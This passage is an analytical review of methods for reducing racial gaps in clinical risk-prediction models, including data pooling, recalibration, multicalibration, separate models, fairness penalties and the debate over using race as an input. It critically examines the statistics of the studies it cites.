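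Combining data from several hospitals can also lead a model to learn a misleading shortcut. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to find diseases in chest X-rays from four sources. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of images from one source and 1.3% from another. A model that can recognise an image's source can use it to predict the diagnosis, which makes predictions better for typical patients at each hospital and worse for the rest.

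Compton and colleagues divided the test patients into four groups by hospital and disease status. Adding a second hospital's images lowered accuracy for the worst-served group in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test set included patients from that hospital. In 37 of the 47, accuracy changed as expected if the model had used the shortcut. The study did not compare racial groups, but if most Black patients attended one of the hospitals, the same shortcut would distort their predicted risks too.

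Sharing data between hospitals can still improve a model. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), training on data from seven hospitals together raised the AUROC by about 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. But adding more and more community-hospital data steadily worsened the model's performance at the academic hospitals.

### Black patients at 12 hospitals

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used data from the same 12 hospitals to study how adding patient records affects a model's performance for each racial group. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients to the training set, either from the same hospital or from one of the other 11, and tested the model again. In another experiment, they added patients of only one racial group from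 the other hospital.

The table gives the change in accuracy from the best, middle and worst choice of added hospital, averaged over the 12 test hospitals. These are the logistic regression results:

| Added hospital | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice | +4.2 points | +2.3 points |
| Middle choice | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Worst choice | −4.1 | −3.4 |

Adding records from the same hospital generally helped but was seldom the best choice. At one hospital, it improved accuracy for White patients but not for Black patients.

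Neither the number or share of added Black patients nor the similarity between the hospitals' Black patients predicted the change in accuracy for Black patients. The additions varied enough for a strong effect to show. At the hospital with the fewest Black patients, about 15 of the 1,000 original training patients would be Black, and adding patients from the hospital with the most would bring the number to about 540.

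The one exception came when Tan and colleagues used a neural network for sequences. All three measures then predicted the change for Black patients, though not for other groups. They treat this as an inconsistency and advise against relying on the measures. It could also be a real difference between models, since flexible models can learn more from each group's own records.

These results are hard to interpret because the test groups were so small. At a hospital where 7% of patients are Black, a test set of 400 contains about 28 Black patients, so each one accounts for 3.6 percentage points of the group's accuracy. The test sets would include only six or seven Black patients at the two hospitals where the neural network's accuracy for Black patients improved greatly with added data.

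Picking the best and worst of 12 options exaggerates the effect of chance. If no addition made a real difference and random error had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, the best option would on average appear to gain 4.2 points and the worst to lose 4.2, which is almost exactly the published range for Black patients. The researchers averaged over five rounds of testing, which reduces the error but probably doesn't eliminate it.

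Chance is a less convincing explanation for the range among White patients, who numbered about 175 to 385 in each test set. Their range was more than two-thirds as wide as that of Black patients, so some additions probably had real effects. The study had too few Black test patients to show which additions helped them. If an addition changed whether the model was right for 10% of patients and truly raised accuracy by 4 points, detecting the gain with 80% probability would take about 480 Black test patients, more than twice as many as any test set had.

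Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment in the Boston database, treating emergency, urgent and elective admissions as separate sources. Adding more emergency patients to a model for emergency patients raised accuracy by 0.8 points for White patients and lowered it by 1.0 point for Black patients. Again, the share of Black patients in the training set did not predict the change in accuracy. The published correlation for Black patients is unreliable because it is based on accuracy changes that another table in the paper lists under Hispanic patients. The figures listed for Black patients give a correlation of about −0.25, which is also far from significant with nine data points.

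### Mean discrepancy

Tan and colleagues propose a different way to choose a source, based on how many patients the model flags:

mean discrepancy = |share of patients flagged − share of patients with the outcome|

Suppose 10 of 100 Black patients die and the model flags 30 as likely to die. The mean discrepancy, the difference between the share flagged and the share who die, is 0.20. At least 20 of the flags must be wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 80%. In general, accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the mean discrepancy. The researchers therefore recommend adding records from the source that most reduces the discrepancy for the group they want to help. If a model flags too many Black patients because it was trained on patients with a higher death rate, adding records from a population with a lower rate could correct this.

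In their experiments, additions that reduced the discrepancy for a minority group also tended to raise accuracy for that group. This follows partly from how the two measures are defined. The discrepancy is the difference between the numbers of false positives and false negatives, divided by the number of patients, while inaccuracy is their sum divided by the same number. If nearly all of a model's errors are false positives, the two are almost equal.

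A low discrepancy doesn't guarantee good predictions. If 10 of 100 patients die and the model flags 10 patients who all survive, the discrepancy is zero and accuracy is 80%. If it flags nobody, the discrepancy is 0.10 and accuracy is 90%, although it still misses every death. Accuracy is therefore also a poor measure when few patients have the outcome.

As written, the rule calculates the discrepancy from the test patients' outcomes and then measures the benefit on those same patients, which makes the chosen source look better than it is. To avoid this, a hospital would need a separate set of patients for choosing the source, but it already has too few Black patients with known outcomes. It would also have to obtain every candidate source and train a model with each before choosing one.

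### AEquity: more records or a different outcome?

More data cannot fix a model that predicts the wrong thing. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, present a method called AEquity that is meant to show early on whether to collect more records or change the outcome. It has four steps:

1. Take a small sample with equal numbers of Black and White patients.
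2. For each group and each possible outcome, train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then tries to rebuild it. Repeat this with increasing numbers of records.
3. Use the resulting learning curve to calculate a score, expressed as the base-2 logarithm of a number of records. A higher score means that the group is harder to learn.
4. Compare the scores. If Black and White patients with the same label have very different scores, look for an outcome with a smaller difference. If the score for both groups together is no higher than the separate ones, collect equal numbers from each. If combining them raises the score, collect mainly from the group that is harder to learn.

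The researchers tried the method on the health-cost data from Obermeyer and colleagues, using 1,024 patients. Among patients at high risk, the scores of Black and White patients differed by 0.47 (0.36 to 0.52) when the outcome was total cost. When the outcome was the number of chronic conditions, the difference was not significant (−0.04 to 0.16). This comparison therefore supports using chronic conditions as the outcome, as does other research. A small sample was enough for the comparison, but researchers still had to propose chronic conditions as an alternative.

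For chest X-rays, they used the scores to decide which patients to add until the training set had 30,000 images. They report that the AUROC gap between Black and White patients shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. The AUROCs themselves are less impressive. The table shows some of them before and after for two networks, an older type called ResNet-50 and a stronger one called a vision transformer:

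| Finding and network | White, before and after | Black, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue, ResNet-50 | 0.69 and 0.70 | 0.64 and 0.69 |
| Pneumonia, ResNet-50 | 0.67 and 0.65 | 0.64 and 0.64 |
| Consolidation (fluid-filled lung), ResNet-50 | 0.67 and 0.63 | 0.65 and 0.61 |
| Pneumonia, transformer | 0.778 and 0.778 | 0.771 and 0.784 |
| Consolidation, transformer | 0.790 and 0.795 | 0.737 and 0.744 |
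| Air around the lung, transformer | 0.818 and 0.808 | 0.744 and 0.737 |

For collapsed lung tissue, performance improved greatly for Black patients and did not worsen for White patients. For pneumonia, ResNet-50's gap narrowed only because the model got worse for White patients. For consolidation, it got worse for both groups, a result the researchers count as a 29% reduction in bias. The transformer clearly improved for Black patients only on pneumonia, and its two largest gaps barely changed. For four of the nine findings, the method's recommended racial mix was the existing one.

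Gulamali and colleagues also predicted deaths in a national health survey and reduced the AUROC gap by 0.08 (0.07 to 0.09). But when they added Black patients, they also changed the outcome from death within one year to death within five years, so the added data may explain only part of the reduction. It is also unclear why they added Black patients. The published scores are 7.0 for White patients and 6.6 for Black patients, so the method's own rule would have favoured adding White patients.

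### When more records helped

Adding records helped most when they came from people similar to those the model would serve. In the census experiment, a larger training set improved accuracy when the mix stayed constant, and in intensive care the most similar hospitals were the safest to add. Patients' characteristics must also relate to the outcome in a similar way, which matching the racial mix does not ensure.

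Adding a group's records seems to matter most when the training set has almost none, as with the prostate scans, or when the group's input data differ from other patients' data. Otherwise, adding Black patients' records had little effect on glucose predictions and no predictable effect on most of the intensive-care models. More records also help only if the recorded outcome measures the same thing in both groups.

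A hospital that obtains records from a few hundred more Black patients has to decide how many to use for training and how many to keep for testing. If it uses nearly all of them for training, the model may improve, but the hospital may have too few test records to tell.

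## Can recalibration, separate models or the use of race as an input close the gap?

Recalibration can remove much of a calibration gap between Black and White patients if the hospital has enough Black patients with known outcomes, but it doesn't improve the ranking of patients within either group. Separate models for each race have had mixed results, probably because each is trained on fewer records. Penalising group differences during training has rarely benefited any group. Adding race as a predictor often corrects an underestimate of Black patients' risk, but whether a model should use race depends partly on values.

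### Recalibrating for each group

Recalibration leaves the model alone and corrects its output. For each group g, a statistician fits the same small regression that measures calibration, then uses it to adjust the predictions:

corrected log-odds = a_g + b_g × log-odds of the predicted risk

The intercept a_g raises or lowers every prediction in the group, and the slope b_g spreads the predictions out or pulls them together. In the invented example at the start, Black patients with scores of 10% and 30% had real risks of 15% and 45%. An intercept of 0.76 and a slope of 1.14 correct both scores. Adjusting only the intercept gives 16.6% and 43.4%, which is nearly as accurate.

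Neither correction changes the AUROC, so recalibration can't help with a model that ranks Black patients poorly, as several intensive-care models seem to do.

Estimating the intercept takes far fewer patients than estimating the slope. If 30% of Black patients have the outcome, the margin of error on their outcome rate is 9 percentage points with 100 patients and 3 points with 1,000. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the slope would run from about 0.4 to 1.8 with 100 patients and from 0.9 to 1.4 with 1,000. Even with 1,000 patients, a hospital could not tell whether the slope differs from 1, so one with a few hundred would probably do better to adjust only the intercept.

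A 20% margin of error on the O:E ratio requires about 100 patients with the outcome, so rarer outcomes require larger groups. If 2% of Black patients have the outcome, the group must include about 5,000 Black patients.

A hospital that recalibrates by race has to know each patient's race when it calculates the score. This in effect makes race an input to the model, so objections to using race as a predictor also apply to recalibration by race.

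### Multicalibration

Correcting a model's average prediction for each race can leave errors in smaller groups. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 20% for everyone, and its patients are Black women, Black men, White women and White men in equal numbers. The real risk is 30% for Black women and 20% for everyone else. A hospital could correct the averages for Black patients, White patients, women and men in turn until all four were right. The predictions would then be 27.5% for Black women, 22.5% for Black men and White women, and 17.5% for White men, so each group's prediction would still be off by 2.5 percentage points.

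Multicalibration is an algorithm that deals with overlapping groups like these. It works as follows:

1. List the subgroups, including combinations such as Black women under 40.
2. In each subgroup, and within each band of predicted risk, compare the average prediction with the observed outcome rate.
3. If the difference is larger than a chosen tolerance, shift those predictions by the difference.
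4. Repeat until no difference exceeds the tolerance, because each shift also changes the averages of overlapping subgroups.

The procedure always ends. Each shift lowers the Brier score on the patients used for the correction, and that score can't fall below zero.

*Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) applied the algorithm to the PCE, which predicts the risk of heart attack and stroke, and to FRAX, which predicts the risk of fractures. The study used the records of just over a million patients for each model, all from Clalit, an Israeli health provider. It defined subgroups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. The algorithm learned its corrections from 70% of the patients and was tested on the other 30%.

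The variance in calibration-in-the-large between subgroups fell by 98.8% for the PCE and by about 95% for FRAX. Afterwards, the ratio comparing predicted with observed events was between 0.97 and 1.07 for the PCE and between 0.95 and 1.03 for FRAX in the middle 60% of subgroups. The AUROC rose very slightly.

These impressive results come from very large groups. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (2026), the test patients came from the same health provider as the rest, and each subgroup had to include at least 5,000 patients. A hospital with 20,000 patients, a tenth of them Black, would have only 2,000 Black patients. Israeli ethnic categories also differ from American ones, so the study doesn't directly show how the method would work for Black and White patients in the United States.

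Small hospitals might be able to use outcome rates from elsewhere, because multicalibration can work from a group's outcome rate without its individual records. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* used it without individual data on COVID-19 patients, adjusting a baseline model to match the death rates that a Chinese report gave for each age group and sex. A hospital could do the same with published rates for Black patients, although those rates might not fit its own patients.

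Corrections can also go out of date. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, studied multiaccuracy, a simpler, related method that corrects only each subgroup's average. They point out that earlier support for using it when patients change over time, or in a new place, was only theoretical.

### Separate models for Black and White patients

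A separate model for Black patients can give a predictor more or less weight than it has for White patients, so it can improve ranking as well as calibration. However, it is trained without White patients' records and loses any information they could have added.

When Tripathi and colleagues trained separate models for Black and White surgical patients in St Louis, the racial differences in error rates narrowed somewhat. The main results give only these differences, which can shrink because predictions improve for Black patients or because they worsen for White patients. The models for Black patients had fairly few deaths to learn from, since about 275 of the 10,207 Black patients died (2.7%), compared with about 1,350 deaths among White patients.

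Separate models did not help in a study of heart failure. *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning* (Kaur, Hughes and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained at Stanford to predict from a patient's ECG whether they would develop heart failure within five years. With all ages combined, the AUROC was similar for Black patients (0.78) and White patients (0.77). Among patients aged 40 or under, it was 0.69 for Black patients (0.64 to 0.75) and 0.80 for White patients (0.78 to 0.81). This gap came mainly from young Black women.

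Kaur and colleagues suggest that some ECG patterns common in healthy Black women look like signs of disease in White patients. If so, a model trained only on Black patients should have learned to ignore those patterns, but it did no better. Neither did a model trained on equal numbers from four racial and ethnic groups. Giving the network each patient's race, age and sex narrowed the gap among young patients, but partly by worsening predictions for the other groups.

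A shortage of data could explain the failure. Only 4% of the patients were Black, so the training set of 88,084 ECGs probably included about 3,500 from Black patients, and fewer still from young Black women. Each ECG consists of 30,000 measurements, far more than the number of predictors available before surgery. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of splitting the data by race from the effect of training on less data, so the experiment doesn't show that separate ECG models would fail with enough records.

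*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of handling race, using the records of the same 4,230 people in southern California who had had surgery for colorectal cancer. They included 554 Black and 2,249 White patients. The cancer returned within three years in 13.8% of the Black patients and 9.5% of the White patients.

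The first model left race out. The second added race and let the effect of cancer stage differ by race. The third let the effect of every predictor differ by race, and the fourth approach used a separate model for each group. The table gives error rates at a risk threshold of 5%. Net benefit is expressed as a percentage of the most any model could achieve.

| Model | AUROC, Black and White | Missed recurrences, Black and White | False alarms, Black and White | Net benefit, Black patients |
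|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race left out | 0.79 and 0.76 | 8.3% and 3.1% | 65% and 69% | 72.5% |
| Race added | 0.76 and 0.76 | 7.0% and 7.9% | 75% and 64% | 70.9% |
| Every effect differs by race | 0.75 and 0.75 | 8.5% and 8.1% | 65% and 64% | 72.4% |
| Separate models | 0.74 and 0.75 | 8.3% and 8.4% | 69% and 62% | 71.4% |

Separate models almost eliminated the gap in missed recurrences, but only because they missed more recurrences among White patients. Among Black patients, they missed the same share as the model without race. The AUROC for Black patients fell from 0.79 to 0.74, although the intervals overlap.

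Overfitting is a likely cause of that fall. The cancer returned in only about 76 of the Black patients, too few to estimate the separate model's dozen or more weights reliably. Under the sample-size formula of Riley and colleagues, a model with a yes-or-no outcome and 20 predictors would need about 1,700 Black patients, three times as many as this study had. Letting weights differ by race also caused overfitting in the combined model, whose calibration slope for all patients dropped from 1.00 to 0.83.

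Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022) had more success with models customised for demographic groups, which predicted hospital deaths and cancer survival better for minority patients than a single model did. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* (2025) also favours separate models. A shared model predicted a five-year risk of about 28% for Black patients, of whom almost 36% had the outcome. The model trained on Black patients predicted about 30%, and 33% had the outcome. But changing the shared model's intercept could probably correct its 8-percentage-point underestimate, and this takes far fewer patients than training a new model.

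### Penalising unfairness during training

Training normally minimises the average prediction error. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

quantity to minimise = average prediction error + λ × difference between groups

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller difference between groups. The difference can be in AUROC, in prediction error, or in the scores of patients with the same outcome. Penalising the difference in scores pushes the model towards equal error rates.

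Another approach tries to improve results for whichever group has the worst ones. After each round of training, the program updates each group's weight:

new weight = old weight × exp(η × the group's error), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

A larger η makes the weights change faster. The method can fail badly when one group's outcomes are harder to predict. In the invented example, perfectly calibrated scores had a Brier score of 0.1875 for Black patients and 0.15 for White patients. Starting from equal weights with η at 1, the program would give Black patients 98% of the weight after 100 rounds. If the available predictors hold no further information about Black patients' outcomes, the extra weight won't help them and may make predictions worse for White patients.

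In a 2022 study of statins, Pfohl and colleagues compared models that predicted the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. Some were trained in the ordinary way, on all patients or on each group separately. Others used fairness methods, which aimed to reduce group differences or to improve results for the worst-performing group. Patients were grouped by characteristics that included race, ethnicity, sex and conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease. The fairness methods typically did not improve performance or net benefit for any group.

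An earlier comparison, *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020), covered several health databases, outcomes and ways of grouping patients. Penalising differences between groups' predictions almost always worsened performance within groups. Its effect on differences between groups in calibration and ranking varied between experiments.

These poor results are expected when outcome rates differ between groups, because calibration and equal error rates then usually conflict. A penalty on unequal error rates has to distort the scores or make the model rank patients less accurately. When a group is small, the penalty may also push the model to correct a gap that is only due to chance.

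Pfohl and colleagues recommend training the model in the ordinary way, then choosing a threshold that takes account of calibration, benefit and harm. If the scores are badly calibrated in one group, a hospital can move the threshold for that group instead of correcting the scores. In the invented example, 500 high-risk Black patients went untreated at a treatment threshold of 35%. They would be treated if the threshold were lowered to 30% for Black patients alone.

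Setting different thresholds for different groups helped in the Stanford ECG study. The best single threshold for all patients was 20%. Lowering it to 15% for Black women aged 40 or under raised the share of heart failure cases found by 21 percentage points and the positive predictive value by 3 points. A lower threshold normally reduces the positive predictive value, so the increase may be due to chance in a small group. Kaur and colleagues gave the two measures equal weight when choosing thresholds, without accounting for how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm.

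### The case for including race

If Black patients have a higher risk than White patients with the same recorded characteristics, a model without race averages the two risks. Suppose the real risk is 15% for Black patients and 10% for White patients, and 90% of the patients are White. The model predicts 10.5% for everyone, which is half a point too high for White patients and 4.5 points too low for Black patients. The prediction is further off for Black patients because they are the smaller group. More training records would not fix this unless they contained new information about the patients.

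The largest recent test shows the same pattern. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, removed race and ethnicity from a model that helps doctors decide how often to screen women for breast cancer and whether to add other scans. The data covered 931,186 women. These are the results for women screened every year:

| | With race | Without race |
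|---|---|---|
| Expected ÷ observed advanced cancers, Black women | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Expected ÷ observed advanced cancers, White women | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| AUROC, Black women | 0.653 | 0.656 |
| Black women flagged as intermediate or high risk | 58.5% | 24.1% |
| Black women with advanced cancer who were flagged | 75.3% | 47.5% |

The ratios of exactly 1.00 are no more informative than those of Harris and colleagues, because the researchers again seem to have tested a model with race terms on its own training data. But the fall to 0.61 (0.53 to 0.70) shows how much risk the other predictors don't capture.

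The AUROC for Black women hardly changed, so a hospital that checked only AUROC would conclude that removing race had done no harm.

Including race also makes the model flag many more Black women who will never have advanced cancer. About 0.08% of the Black women had it each year, or roughly 0.5% over six years. At that rate, including race flags about 250 extra Black women for each additional cancer caught.

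The results from Khor and colleagues are less clear than their conclusion that leaving race out can harm minority patients. Adding race improved calibration for Black patients, with the calibration slope falling from 1.51 (1.08 to 1.93) to 1.09 (0.76 to 1.45). However, missed recurrences fell only from 8.3% to 7.0%, or by about one patient, while false alarms rose by nearly 50. Net benefit for Black patients was slightly lower when race was included. At a threshold of 5%, the model flags most patients with or without race, so better calibration made little difference to decisions.

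Including race can also let a model weight other predictors differently for Black and White patients. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied colorectal cancer in 53,805 Black and 24,031 White people from the American south-east. A reported family history of the disease raised the odds of getting it within ten years by 74% for White participants, but made no difference for Black participants. Black participants were less likely to know their family history and less likely to report a positive one, even though they had higher cancer rates.

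A model without race treats "no family history" as equally strong evidence of low risk for everyone. Such a model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race, and letting the effect of family history differ by race, improved calibration for both groups. The AUROC for Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611, but they made up 74.4% of the half with higher predicted risk, up from 66.1%.

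The same problem probably affects hospital models. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found that the amount of family history recorded for 522,105 primary-care patients differed by race and ethnicity.

### The case against race terms

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) made the best-known case against using race as a model input. They argue that race often predicts an outcome because of past inequity, such as poorer access to care. Using race can then direct care away from Black patients by treating the effects of that inequity as a fixed fact about them. They want developers to ask whether there is good evidence for including race, whether there is a plausible reason for the difference, and whether including it would reduce or worsen inequity.

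The clearest example of harm from using race as an input is in estimating kidney function. Doctors estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) reports that the race adjustment raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, based on the conjecture that they had more muscle and so produced more creatinine. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated function falls to 20. The adjustment would have raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 21, so the patient could not yet have started building up waiting time. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

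The kidney adjustment made Black patients look healthier, whereas the race terms in the cancer models raise their predicted risk and so lead to more screening. Evidence that one kind of race term does harm is therefore only weak evidence that the other does.

Opponents of race terms also argue, against both kinds, that if muscle mass, family history or access to care is what matters, the model should include a direct measure of it. Race is a crude substitute because it gives the same adjustment to Black patients who differ greatly in these respects. A race term can also make a data problem less visible, so that nobody improves the records. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson partly agree, and write that medicine needs both better data and models that allow for bad data.

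Removing race from an algorithm doesn't by itself make it fair. Khor and colleagues cite studies in which removing race from a kidney equation made it underestimate kidney function by different amounts in Black and White people. An underestimate can lead to an earlier transplant referral, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug that weak kidneys cannot clear.

*Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023) reviewed 17 studies of how 18 algorithms affected racial disparities. The studies linked 13 of the algorithms to continued or worse disparities, and at least nine of those 13 did not use race.

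### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of the dispute is about facts that researchers can test. One is whether race still improves predictions for new Black patients once a model includes better measures of the likely causes. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson partly tested this by adding education, income and health insurance, and family history remained less informative for Black participants. They could not add an accurate family history, which would have been the most direct test. Researchers could also test whether patients live longer or avoid more needless treatment under one model than the other. The breast and colorectal cancer studies don't show this because they compare only predictions.

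Other parts of the dispute are about values. Two people could accept every figure in the breast cancer study and still disagree about whether catching one more cancer is worth flagging 250 more women. They could also disagree about whether a doctor should ever treat two otherwise identical patients differently because of race. Better calibration will not persuade someone who thinks that doing so is wrong in itself.

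Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues take a middle position in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (2024). A panel of 14 experts agreed on 31 statements, each supported by at least 75% of members. The panel generally objected to using race in prediction models, because it encourages doctors to think of race as biological, but made exceptions depending on the decision the model informs.

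When a patient and doctor are deciding on a treatment, a prediction that is too high or too low can do harm, so the patient needs the most accurate one. The panel accepts race as a predictor for such decisions if its effect is statistically robust, large enough to matter clinically, and not explained by other information the doctor could obtain. It does not say how much improvement in calibration would be enough.

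When a score determines who gets a scarce resource, such as an organ or a ventilator, patients want the score that gives them priority, whether or not it is accurate. The panel says that accuracy alone cannot make such a system fair, and that the people affected should have a say in the rules and a way to appeal. The panel would limit the use of race to cases where leaving it out would harm people of colour.

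In three studies that Tipton and colleagues reviewed, illness scores proposed for rationing intensive care did not use race but overestimated Black patients' risk of death compared with White patients'. Rationing would have favoured patients with better chances of survival, so Black patients could have lost places that accurate predictions would have given them.

The panel also wants hospitals to tell patients when a model uses race, and to record race the way the model's developers did. Recording it that way is hard when race is missing or wrong in so many records.

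*The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions in the United States have stopped using race-based tools. Some of these tools made Black patients look healthier and others made them look sicker, so the effects of removing race are likely to vary by tool.

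Under a new rule, the Department of Health and Human Services will no longer treat unequal effects on racial groups as a test of discrimination under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). A hospital might therefore face more legal risk from a model that uses race as an input than from one that leaves race out and underestimates Black patients' risk. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) argues that hospital leaders should set their own standards as federal requirements narrow, and gives criteria for deciding when to keep race in a model.
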